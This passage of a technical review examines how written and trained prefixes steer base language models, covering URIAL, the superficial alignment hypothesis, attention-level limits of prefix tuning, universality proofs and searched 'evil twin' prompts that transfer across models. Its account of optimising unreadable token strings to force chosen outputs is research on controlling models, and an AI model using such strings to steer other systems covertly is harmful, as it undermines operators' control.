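| IFEval, 70B | 30.9% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| MT-Bench, 7B | 2.24 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 4.02 | 5.71 |
| MT-Bench, 70B | 3.46 | 5.34 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 6.31 |

URIAL lowered the 7B model's IFEval score and made almost no difference at 70B. The prefix makes the model answer like an assistant, but doesn't make it more likely to meet a request's specific requirements. It may even make the model less likely to meet them, because each example demonstrates one fixed style. Under the earlier definition of acting as an instruction, this weakens the view that URIAL brings out general instruction following.

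Fine-tuning on LIMA had nearly the same weakness, though. URIAL and LIMA score within a point of each other on IFEval at both sizes, while the official models score much higher. This suggests that much of what URIAL lacks comes from the quantity and kind of post-training data, and that a lightly fine-tuned model would lack it too.

A prefix may also preserve abilities that fine-tuning damages. On a test of factual questions, the 70B model scored 42.2% with no prefix and 34.3% with URIAL, while the official chat model scored 29.4%. Some of the drop is an artefact, because the scoring looked for the answer in the first sentence, where an assistant often puts a greeting. On 100 items from a test of using software tools, a version of the prefix with different markers and answers from GPT-4 scored 57.9%, against 41.3% for the chat model.

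That second result affects how to interpret *ContractBench* (2026), in which ten base models, including versions of Qwen 3.5, all scored 0% on 33 tasks that require tool calls. *ContractBench* attributes these scores to base models' lack of a chat template and a tool-call format. A prefix can show a format, so scores measured without a prefix give little evidence about the limits of prefixes.

### Newer and smaller base models

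In *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025) repeated the URIAL comparison with models from two newer families, again with grades from 1 to 5. EuroLLM 9B scored 4.27 with the prefix and 4.29 after tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.85 with the prefix and 4.62 after tuning. They suspect the gap is larger for Llama because its developers further trained the tuned version on preferences between answers, and EuroLLM's did not.

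The prefix helped smaller models less. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.70 with URIAL and 4.20 after tuning, and 13.4% of its answers with URIAL either never stopped or contained unrequested computer code. With twelve demonstrations instead of three, EuroLLM 9B scored slightly higher than its tuned version in English, but the best number of demonstrations varied by model and language.

In mathematics, far shorter text can have a larger effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer. These tokens come after the question, so they aren't strictly a prefix, but the weights stay frozen. Starting the answer with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored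 75%. With Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about the level of its trained counterpart.

Wang and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the gain than Zhang and colleagues, who recovered a third with "Alright". Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model and competition problems, and Wang and colleagues searched for a good opening for each model, so the share that an opening recovers evidently varies a lot.

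Wang and colleagues traced the effect to the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining. The researchers repeated part of the midtraining but replaced every "okay" with "chicken". When its answers started with "Chicken", the model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data likewise made "Think duck duck goose" about as effective as the usual instruction.

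The ordinary meaning of the words is irrelevant here, but that doesn't establish the surface account, because someone who had only read books in which people say "duck duck goose" to mean "step by step" would also understand the new phrase. The "Okay" and "chicken" results fit the evidence account best, because the opening word marks a kind of document in which careful reasoning usually follows.

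### Superficial alignment

The 2023 LIMA paper proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training as an assistant, teaches it which format to use with people. URIAL seemed to be striking evidence for this because it changed no weights.

People have interpreted the hypothesis in at least three ways: that tuning changes only style, that a small amount of information is enough for good performance, or that a small amount is enough for the best performance a model can reach. Critics have mostly attacked the third interpretation by showing that scores keep rising with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses an interpretation close to the first, defining superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling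 tokens. It tests this by training only the model's output layer, which proved insufficient for reasoning tasks.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make the second meaning precise. They define a task $T$ by a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of reaching a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that does it:

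$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model without counting the model's size toward the program's length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one with a pretrained model. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound on the minimum.

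The program can contain a prompt, a set of examples it fine-tunes the model on, or trained weights. Its length includes the Python script and this material, but not standard software libraries.

A prompt takes up less room than its characters suggest, because the program can use the model to decompress it. The method is arithmetic coding. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities under the model. Keep the piece for the actual first token, divide that piece among the possible second tokens, and continue. The last piece has a width equal to the probability of the whole prompt $s$, and specifying a number inside it takes about

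$$-\log_2 p_\theta(s) = -\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(s_i \mid s_{<i}) \text{ bits}.$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final width is 1/64 and encoding them takes 6 bits. To decompress the prompt, the program repeats the divisions and checks which piece contains the number. Ordinary prose takes few bits to encode, while a token with a probability of one in 128,000 takes 17.

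### What a few thousand bits can do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3 on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 4,358-bit program, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. For translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

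The paper's text doesn't name the method behind the 4,358-bit result. A prompt is the obvious candidate, because across the tests prompts mostly scored best at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on compressed examples at the middle lengths, and stored weights at the longest. The script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits, which would leave 654 for the prompt itself. The script for fine-tuning on examples takes 2,832 bits, which would leave 1,526 for the examples. Either method is possible, so the result shows how little information the model needed but doesn't establish that a prefix could supply it.

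The comparison may also underrate prompts at medium lengths. The team added demonstrations only until a single GPU ran out of memory, and tried one hand-written URIAL-style prompt per task. They fine-tuned on up to 32,768 examples and on the full datasets.

These models are a cleaner test than most recent base models because the team took them from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before midtraining introduced instruction data to Olmo 3. Pretraining was necessary, since the best program for a randomly initialised 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 1.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model.

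The results support the second meaning of the hypothesis, that a little information can greatly improve performance, but they are evidence against the third. All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best IFEval scores, and programs of that length store trained weights. SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion bits for its best mathematics score, roughly the size of all its weights. The results don't settle whether tuning changes only style, because the length of a program doesn't determine what kind of change it makes. A half-kilobyte program could specify where to put the final answer or get the model to reason before answering.

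The post-trained models needed much shorter programs. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed 5 million bits for its best mathematics score and 25 million for its best IFEval score, whereas the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. However, the post-training data for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included training sets for these two tasks, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the drop in program length. The post-trained models had also been through midtraining, so the drop can't be attributed to post-training alone.

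## Trained prefixes and the limits of any prefix

Almost all the prefixes discussed so far are text that somebody wrote or selected. Soft prompts give an optimiser more freedom, so trained prefixes are a better guide to the most a prefix can do. They also suit mathematical analysis, and some of the limits researchers have proved apply to written prefixes too.

### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

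Li and Liang wanted GPT-2 to turn table entries such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop" into sentences such as "Starbucks serves coffee." In early trials, written instructions failed with GPT-2 and with BART, another pretrained model, and worked only with GPT-3. Prefix tuning replaces the instruction with trained vectors:

1. Choose a number of prefix positions, ten by default. Give each position its own key and value at every layer. In GPT-2, each of these is a vector of 1,024 numbers.
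2. Run the model on a training input followed by the correct output. At every layer, the attention heads can draw on the prefix's keys and values as if they came from earlier tokens.
3. Calculate how a small change in each prefix number would affect the probability of the correct output, and adjust the numbers to raise it.
4. Repeat over the whole dataset, ten times by default, and save the prefix.

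Prefix tuning maximises the same probability as fine-tuning but keeps the model's weights frozen. Adjusting the prefix numbers directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang used an extra network to generate them from a smaller matrix, then discarded that network after training.

A finished prefix for a table task contains about 250,000 numbers. Prefix tuning roughly matched full fine-tuning on three table datasets while training only 0.1% as many parameters. It did better than fine-tuning on average when training data were scarce, and also did better on tables about unfamiliar topics. It did slightly worse at summarising news articles with BART, even with a larger prefix equal to 2% of the model's parameters, scoring 36.05 on ROUGE-L (a measure of overlap with reference summaries) against 37.25 for fine-tuning.

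Prompt tuning, introduced by Lester and colleagues, is simpler because it trains vectors only at the input layer. In the largest T5 model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 parameters. Their default of 100 vectors has 409,600 parameters, compared with 11 billion weights in the model.

Lester and colleagues used a version of T5 with no labelled task data in its pretraining, so their results concern a base model, though an unusual one. T5 is pretrained to fill gaps in a text, and its output during pretraining always begins with a special marker. They suspected that a prompt alone would struggle to override this pattern, so they first trained the model further on ordinary text continuation, for up to 100,000 steps, and then froze it. Without this extra training, some mid-sized models never learned to give a permitted answer on many tasks and scored zero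 on them. The evidence account roughly predicts this failure for a kind of output that was missing from pretraining, although the largest model did well even without the extra training.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, prompt tuning did worse than full fine-tuning in small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters. At that size, even a soft prompt of one vector gave strong results. Trained vectors did far better than written prefixes. A prompt-tuned T5-Large beat GPT-3 prompted with demonstrations, although GPT-3 is over 220 times larger.

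These results are from 2021, and more recent comparisons are less favourable. *Prefix-Tuning+* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared prefix tuning with full fine-tuning and LoRA on three classification datasets, using few training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B-Chat: prefix | LoRA | Full | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: prefix | LoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
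| GoEmotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 |
| DBpedia | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| BIG-bench | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 |

Prefix tuning came last every time. Some caution about the exact gaps is warranted because the paper proposes a replacement for prefix tuning, and both models had already been instruction-tuned. Full fine-tuning also did much worse than LoRA in one case, which suggests that the training settings mattered a lot. But according to the paper, few people now use prefix tuning on leading models, and LoRA has largely taken its place.

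### What a prefix does in one attention layer

The reason for the poor results might lie in how attention treats a prefix. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is a score for the match between query and key, divided by the sum of all the scores:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{r \le i} s_{ir}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. Now add a prefix with a single position, whose score is $s_{iP}$ and whose value is $v_P$. The scores of the input tokens don't change, but the sum in the denominator grows. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of attention that the prefix receives:

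$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_{iP}}{s_{iP} + \sum_{r \le i} s_{ir}}.$$

Each input token's weight is then $(1-\alpha_i)\,a_{ij}$, and the head's output becomes

$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i v_P.$$

The new output is a weighted average of the old output and the prefix's value. Suppose a head gives two input tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3 and 0.2, so the first token still gets 1.5 times as much attention as the second. If the tokens' values are 10 and 0, the old output is 6. If the prefix's value is 2, the new output is $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$.

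With a longer prefix, a weighted average of the values at all the prefix positions replaces $v_P$. The derivation holds for hard prompts, soft prompts and prefix tuning, provided that the prefix does not change the input tokens' queries, keys and values. This condition holds at the first layer but generally not at later ones.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, conclude that a prefix can't change the relative attention a head gives to different input tokens. If "tomato" attends more to "salad" than to any other input token, no prefix can change that. A one-token prefix can only push the head's output in one direction, which is the same for every input. A longer prefix can push it in a few such directions, but in practice it may not use them separately, because the trained prefixes they examined divided attention among their positions in nearly the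 same way for every input. Fine-tuning can change the relative attention among input tokens because it can change the queries and keys.

In one experiment, a very small transformer with a single layer and a single head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning for the same task gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that order.

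Another small model learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so its accuracy on each was about 25%. A prefix with one position per layer raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues think the model computes all four answers in parallel and the prefix selects one. In the evidence account's terms, pretraining supplied four equally probable sources, and the prefix made one of them almost certain.

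A trained prefix could also combine familiar tasks. With a trained prefix, a 40-layer model that had learned the same four tasks reached 93% on a new task, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, which needs a skill that none of the four tasks teaches. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the failure. In a four-layer model, LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

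### Why later layers weaken the limit

The second layer doesn't receive the same activations with a prefix as without one. If the first layer's output at position $i$ was $t_i$, it is now $\alpha_i \mu + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$, where $\mu$ is the prefix's value vector. Suppose the second layer compares positions through a matrix $H$, so that the score before exponentiation was proportional to $t_i^\top H t_j$. With the prefix, it is proportional to

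$$(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H \mu + \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H \mu.$$

The second term depends on the token at $j$, so it can change the ratios. For instance, a prefix could make a head attend more to numbers wherever they occur. Unlike fine-tuning, a prefix can't change $H$, which determines how the content of one token affects how much it attends to another.

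This calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks between attention layers, which can turn a simple shift into a complicated change. Petrov and colleagues therefore claim only that prefix tuning in deep models is "potentially less expressive" than full fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems.

*Prefix-Tuning+* found that a trained prefix substantially changed attention patterns in Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though prefix tuning performed badly on that model. An inability to change attention therefore can't explain the bad results in the table above. The paper attributes them to the trade-off in $\alpha_i$ instead. If every position had the same score, a prefix of ten positions would get 10% of the attention when the input has 90 tokens, but only 1% when it has 990. Lengthening the prefix restores its influence but reduces the input's.

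To avoid this competition, the team moved the trained part outside the attention head and added its output separately. Llama's accuracy rose to 45.2% on GoEmotions, 92.7% on DBpedia and 71.2% on BIG-bench. But they had also replaced the prefix's keys and values with a more flexible, freely trained matrix. That flexibility could explain the improvement, so it isn't clear that the competition was the main problem.

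### Proofs that a prompt can produce almost any function

Other theoretical results seem to contradict this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. Each prefix vector acts as an entry in a lookup table. Part of it marks a point among the possible inputs, and the rest gives the output for that point. The head averages these outputs, giving more weight to entries whose points are closer to the actual input. With enough entries, the average approximates the function to any desired accuracy.

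The result is consistent with the derivation above because the prefix contains the whole function, so the head never has to compare parts of the input in a new way. The input in the central proof is a single vector, so there are no ratios between input tokens to change. For longer inputs, the proof needs a transformer whose depth grows with sequence length.

The weights are also constructed rather than trained, although the paper calls the model pretrained. The theorem therefore establishes that some transformer exists for which every function in the class has a prefix. It does not establish this for GPT-2 or any other trained model.

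The prefix may also have to be extremely long. For a sphere of dimension $m$ (at least 8) and an error of at most $\epsilon$, the length that the theorem guarantees is enough grows as $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. With $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies this length by more than $10^{113}$. A much shorter prefix might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Related proofs depend on the same freedom to choose the transformer. *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens needed by putting a specially designed function in the transformer's first layer. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) instead takes a single-layer transformer as given and constructs small datasets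 that prompt tuning can't make it memorise. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) adds that the universality proof for prefixes includes no optimisation method or experiments, so the proof doesn't imply that training would find the prefix.

Soft prompts can produce more different outputs than hard ones in real models. If the model always picks the most probable continuation, a prompt of one real token can produce at most as many different outputs as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues tried all 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-7B and got 24,426 different outputs. When they varied one soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token outputs without searching exhaustively.

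### Random transformers

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that specially built weights aren't necessary. They prove that, with probability one, a transformer with one attention layer and entirely random, untrained weights can approximate any Hölder function if it gets a suitable soft prompt. Hölder functions are a broad class of functions whose output can't change too abruptly as the input changes.

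Their prompt makes the transformer imitate kernel regression, a standard statistical method. To estimate a function at $x$ from examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, kernel regression takes a weighted average of the known outputs in which nearby examples count most:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}},$$

where $h$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. An attention head already computes an average with exponential weights. Hsu and Lai use one prompt vector per example and choose it so that its attention score reproduces the weight in this formula and its value equals $y_i$. If the input has $k$ dimensions, each vector has to satisfy only $k + 2$ linear equations. Vectors in a transformer have many more numbers than that, and random weights almost never make the equations inconsistent. Finally, they raise the scores of all the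 prompt vectors so that the input's attention to itself becomes negligible.

The required length is more reasonable than in the earlier proof, but it still grows quickly with the dimension of the input. For the smoothest functions the proof covers, with inputs that vary in ten dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of prompt vectors. Halving the error takes about 64 times as many vectors, and the vectors must also get larger.

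The examples are in the prompt, and the transformer only averages over them. A soft prompt can therefore succeed without pretraining, as in the coin-flip experiment by Genewein and colleagues. A written prefix is far more restricted because its vectors have to come from the vocabulary. The theorem concerns a single numerical input, not a passage of text.

The theorem also does not mean that ordinary training will find such a prompt. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied prefix tuning to a randomly initialised GPT-2 and did barely better than always guessing the most common label, although the same method worked well on the pretrained model. At least in that experiment, the success of a trained prefix on language tasks depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

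### Controlling one token

Short hard prompts can be surprisingly powerful if the goal is modest. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) call an output reachable from a given text if some prefix, up to a maximum length, makes the model produce that output after the text. The model always chooses its most probable next token. They searched for prefixes for the base models Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B, using excerpts from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

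In at least 97% of cases, a search found a prefix of at most ten tokens that made the model output the token that actually came next in the article. For the model's 75 most probable next tokens, the same search succeeded at least 85% of the time. Some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary became the most probable with a prefix of four tokens or fewer. The true figures may be higher, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prefix exists.

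Controlling one token is much easier than controlling behaviour. Bhargava and colleagues' definition allows a new prefix for every excerpt and every target. With LLaMA-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token prefixes but only 32,000 possible next tokens, so each target has more than $10^{40}$ candidate prefixes on average.

To produce a behaviour, one prefix must work for many inputs. A set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of answers, or about $10^{301}$, so ten-token prefixes can produce only a tiny fraction of them. That fraction probably includes the correct pattern only if the model has learned something that connects the right answers. The instruction account assumes that it has, and success with single tokens doesn't test this assumption.

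The most probable token may also have a low probability, so a model that samples at random may rarely produce it. Even if it does, the rest of the answer can still vary. One token can make a large difference, as "Okay" did to Olmo 3's mathematics scores, but that effect depended on the training data.

### Hard prompts that are too short or too long

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study prefixes that have to work for a whole task, which they define as a finite set of queries, each with one exact answer. They use the same hard prompt for every query and keep the transformer's weights fixed. They measure success by the average of $-\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{query})$, so a good paraphrase of the answer doesn't count. They limit the prompt's length to a polynomial in the length of the answers, such as the square of that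 length.

Under these assumptions, finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Even for a single query and answer, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete. The proof converts any instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a transformer and a task for which a good prompt exists exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution.

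This result concerns the worst case, and its proof uses transformers built for the purpose. It means that no known efficient method can guarantee the best prompt for every model and task. Searching for prompts can still work with ordinary language models, and Bhargava and colleagues' searches usually succeeded.

Another theorem concerns short prompts, those whose length grows more slowly than the answer's. For any given transformer, such a prompt hardly changes the average loss per token once the answer is long enough. This is because each new token of the answer reduces the prompt's share of attention, as described above.

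Under the theorem, a short prefix can still work if the model needs help only with starting the right kind of answer. In the invented tiramisu example, a prefix raised the probability of a recipe from 0.05 to 0.70, a factor of 14. If every individual recipe became 14 times as probable and each was 1,000 tokens long, the average loss per token would fall by only $\ln(14)/1000 \approx 0.0026$. That is almost no change by the theorem's measure, yet the model would go from rarely giving a recipe to usually giving one. The theorem does rule out a short prefix that supplies new information throughout a long answer.

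Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues consider two queries of the same length that end in the same token, and an answer longer than either query. They prove that if a sufficiently long prompt leads the model to give that answer to one query, it makes the answer almost as probable for the other. The prompt takes so much of the attention that the difference between the queries has almost no effect. For $N$ such queries with different answers, the average loss can't fall much below $\ln N$, the loss from giving each answer equal probability.

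Yu and colleagues don't say how long a prefix must be for this to happen in any real language model, and the necessary length could exceed the model's context window. Zhao and colleagues' fifty-example prefixes evidently weren't long enough, because Mistral-7B-v0.2 still answered the new questions. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only certain transformers and tasks.

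A prompt that works on the examples used to find it may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues show that a guarantee against this requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. By their formula, a ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 needs about 90,000 examples to give 95% confidence that its success rate on new queries is within ten percentage points of the measured rate. The guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, so checking a single prompt written in advance takes far fewer examples. An automatic search that tries thousands of candidates is much more likely to find one that suits its examples only by chance.

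## Whether a prefix must be readable

Automatic search often finds prompts that no person would write. If nonsense strings steer a model as well as sentences do, instruction following can't fully explain how prefixes work, unless the strings carry meaning for the model that people miss.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unreadable prompts with nearly the same effect as ordinary ones. They compare two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that context distillation minimises, applied here to whole responses. Write $p^*$ for the ordinary prompt, $p$ for its replacement and $y$ for a whole response. Then

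$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big].$$

To estimate it, one samples responses to the original prompt and averages how much log-probability each loses when the replacement comes first.

The team sampled 100 responses to each prompt, then searched for a string that made those responses as probable as possible. They changed one token at a time, keeping the best change found at each step. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 to guess the prompt from the same responses.

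For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string that reads roughly "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", which had a divergence of 4.4. With natural logarithms, a typical response is about 80 times less probable after this string than after the original prompt, and 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. Over a 200-token response, the probability per token drops by an average of about 2% with the string and 8% with the question, so the question is also fairly close to the original, though the string is closer.

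On 100 prompts with Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from a guess by GPT-4, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. The closest twins therefore began as sentences, and many still contain words from those sentences.

Some twins make more sense to a reader of several languages. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". A search for a twin of "When were atomic weapons first used?" started from arbitrary tokens, with no readable question to copy from, and ended with a string containing "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and most of a Russian word for "use". The string's divergence was 7.5, while GPT-4's three guesses ranged from 6.3 to 28.3.

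Unreadable token strings also vastly outnumber readable ones, so a search that ignores readability will almost always end on an unreadable string, even if equally good sentences exist. When Melamed and colleagues penalised improbable text, the strings became somewhat more fluent but usually moved further from the original prompt. By contrast, *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) reports that starting from readable sentences produced more natural prompts that still steered a model's persona competitively.

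### Transfer to other models

Melamed and colleagues gave the strings they had found on Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original request. The share of responses with the top rating ranged from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 75% for Gemini Pro, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. This is a looser test than KL divergence, since a model can answer a question well without giving the same distribution of responses as it would to the original request. The results still show that the strings do more than exploit quirks of one set of weights.

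For base models, the team used the Pythia family and sentences from a text-completion test. Strings found on the 6.9-billion-parameter model had an average divergence of 19.7 there and 18.0 on the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Strings found on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 there and 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. These averages are much higher than those of the best Vicuna twins, so calling the base-model strings "twins" may be an overstatement.

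### The tokens that do the work

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied six models, five of them base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They took fragments of Wikipedia articles, had each model continue them, and searched for ten-token strings that produced exactly the same continuation. They found 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B.

Of these strings, 73% could be shortened without changing the continuation, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The last token could almost never be removed, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one string contained "critics" and ended with an opening quotation mark, and the model continued "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the strings never occur in Pythia's training corpus, but the pair formed by the string's last token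 and the continuation's first token was about as common as pairs in ordinary text.

The team then replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common alternatives in turn. Some tokens were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others were keywords with a few related ones, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This fits the working definition of an instruction, because a small edit to the meaning changed the output to match. Such clear cases were a minority, though. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time.

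Ordinary text responded to the same edits in similar ways. On average, the team could remove 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia fragments without changing the continuation. Shuffling the tokens ruined the continuation for both kinds of prompt, even when the last token stayed in place, so the effect of both kinds depends on token order as well as which tokens are present.

Melamed and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fillers. When they replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the model's outputs generally changed more for evil twins than for ordinary prompts. The two studies may be compatible, because Melamed and colleagues measured any change in the distribution of responses, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements and checked only the most probable continuation.

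Other unreadable prompts work more crudely. In a sycophancy test where the flattering answer was often labeled "(A)", *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* found that the search could find a string that simply makes that label more probable. The surface account describes this case well, but it doesn't explain why "Iran" can replace "Tehran".

### Answering questions about unreadable text

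A stricter test is whether a model can use facts that appear only in an unreadable passage. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to two sets of 100 passages. One set states invented facts, for example that a company called EcoGardens launched a sustainable packaging initiative. The other contains easy school mathematics problems.

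Researchers made a passage unreadable by shuffling its words, inserting exclamation marks, and then searching for token changes that made two models more likely to translate the result back into the original. They asked the questions in plain English. As a control, they used the shuffled passage from before the search, which still contained all the original words.

| Average accuracy | Original | Shuffled | Unreadable |
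|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Mathematics, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Mathematics, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search added something that the shuffled words lacked, and the effect carried over to models not used in the search, including GPT-4o. Those seven models were all instruction-tuned, but the team also gave the mathematics problems to two base models, with eight readable problems as demonstrations. Mistral-7B solved 38% of the unreadable problems and 71% of the originals, and Llama-3-8B solved 42% and 87%. So the ability to solve unreadable problems doesn't depend on instruction tuning, though both base models lost about half their accuracy.

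Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the words that remain. Removing an original word from the unreadable passage usually changed the model's final activations more than removing other tokens did. Adding the question after the unreadable passage also made the passage's activations more like those for the original, which suggests that the question helps the model put the words in order.

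This account is plausible, but the term "unnatural language" makes the phenomenon sound stranger than it is. One problem begins with Carly collecting 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The unreadable version still contains all three numbers and the words "seastar", "starfish", "collected" and "arms", scattered among fragments of code. A patient person who knew the question might solve it too. Performance was much worse when the team barred the original words from the search, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results are evidence that models can recover meaning from badly damaged text, not that there is a separate language only models can read.

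Another of their controls is weaker than it looks because it can make a problem unsolvable. They kept only the most influential 70% of tokens in each mathematics problem, and Llama-3-70B then solved 24% of the problems, compared with 75% of the unreadable versions. In their printed example, this deletes the number 14, which is needed to work out the answer.

### Whether unreadable prompts use different units

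Two prompts can lead to the same output through different internal computations. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) looked for such differences in two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, by comparing prompts written by people, hard prompts found by search, and soft prompts. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to.

In OPT-1.3b, the written prompts averaged 28.8% accuracy, the searched ones 46.1% and the soft ones 58.0%. One searched prompt for continents places "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name. The search used up to 1,000 solved examples for each type of fact, so some of its advantage over the written prompts may come from learning which answers are common. That may be why this prompt contains the name of a continent.

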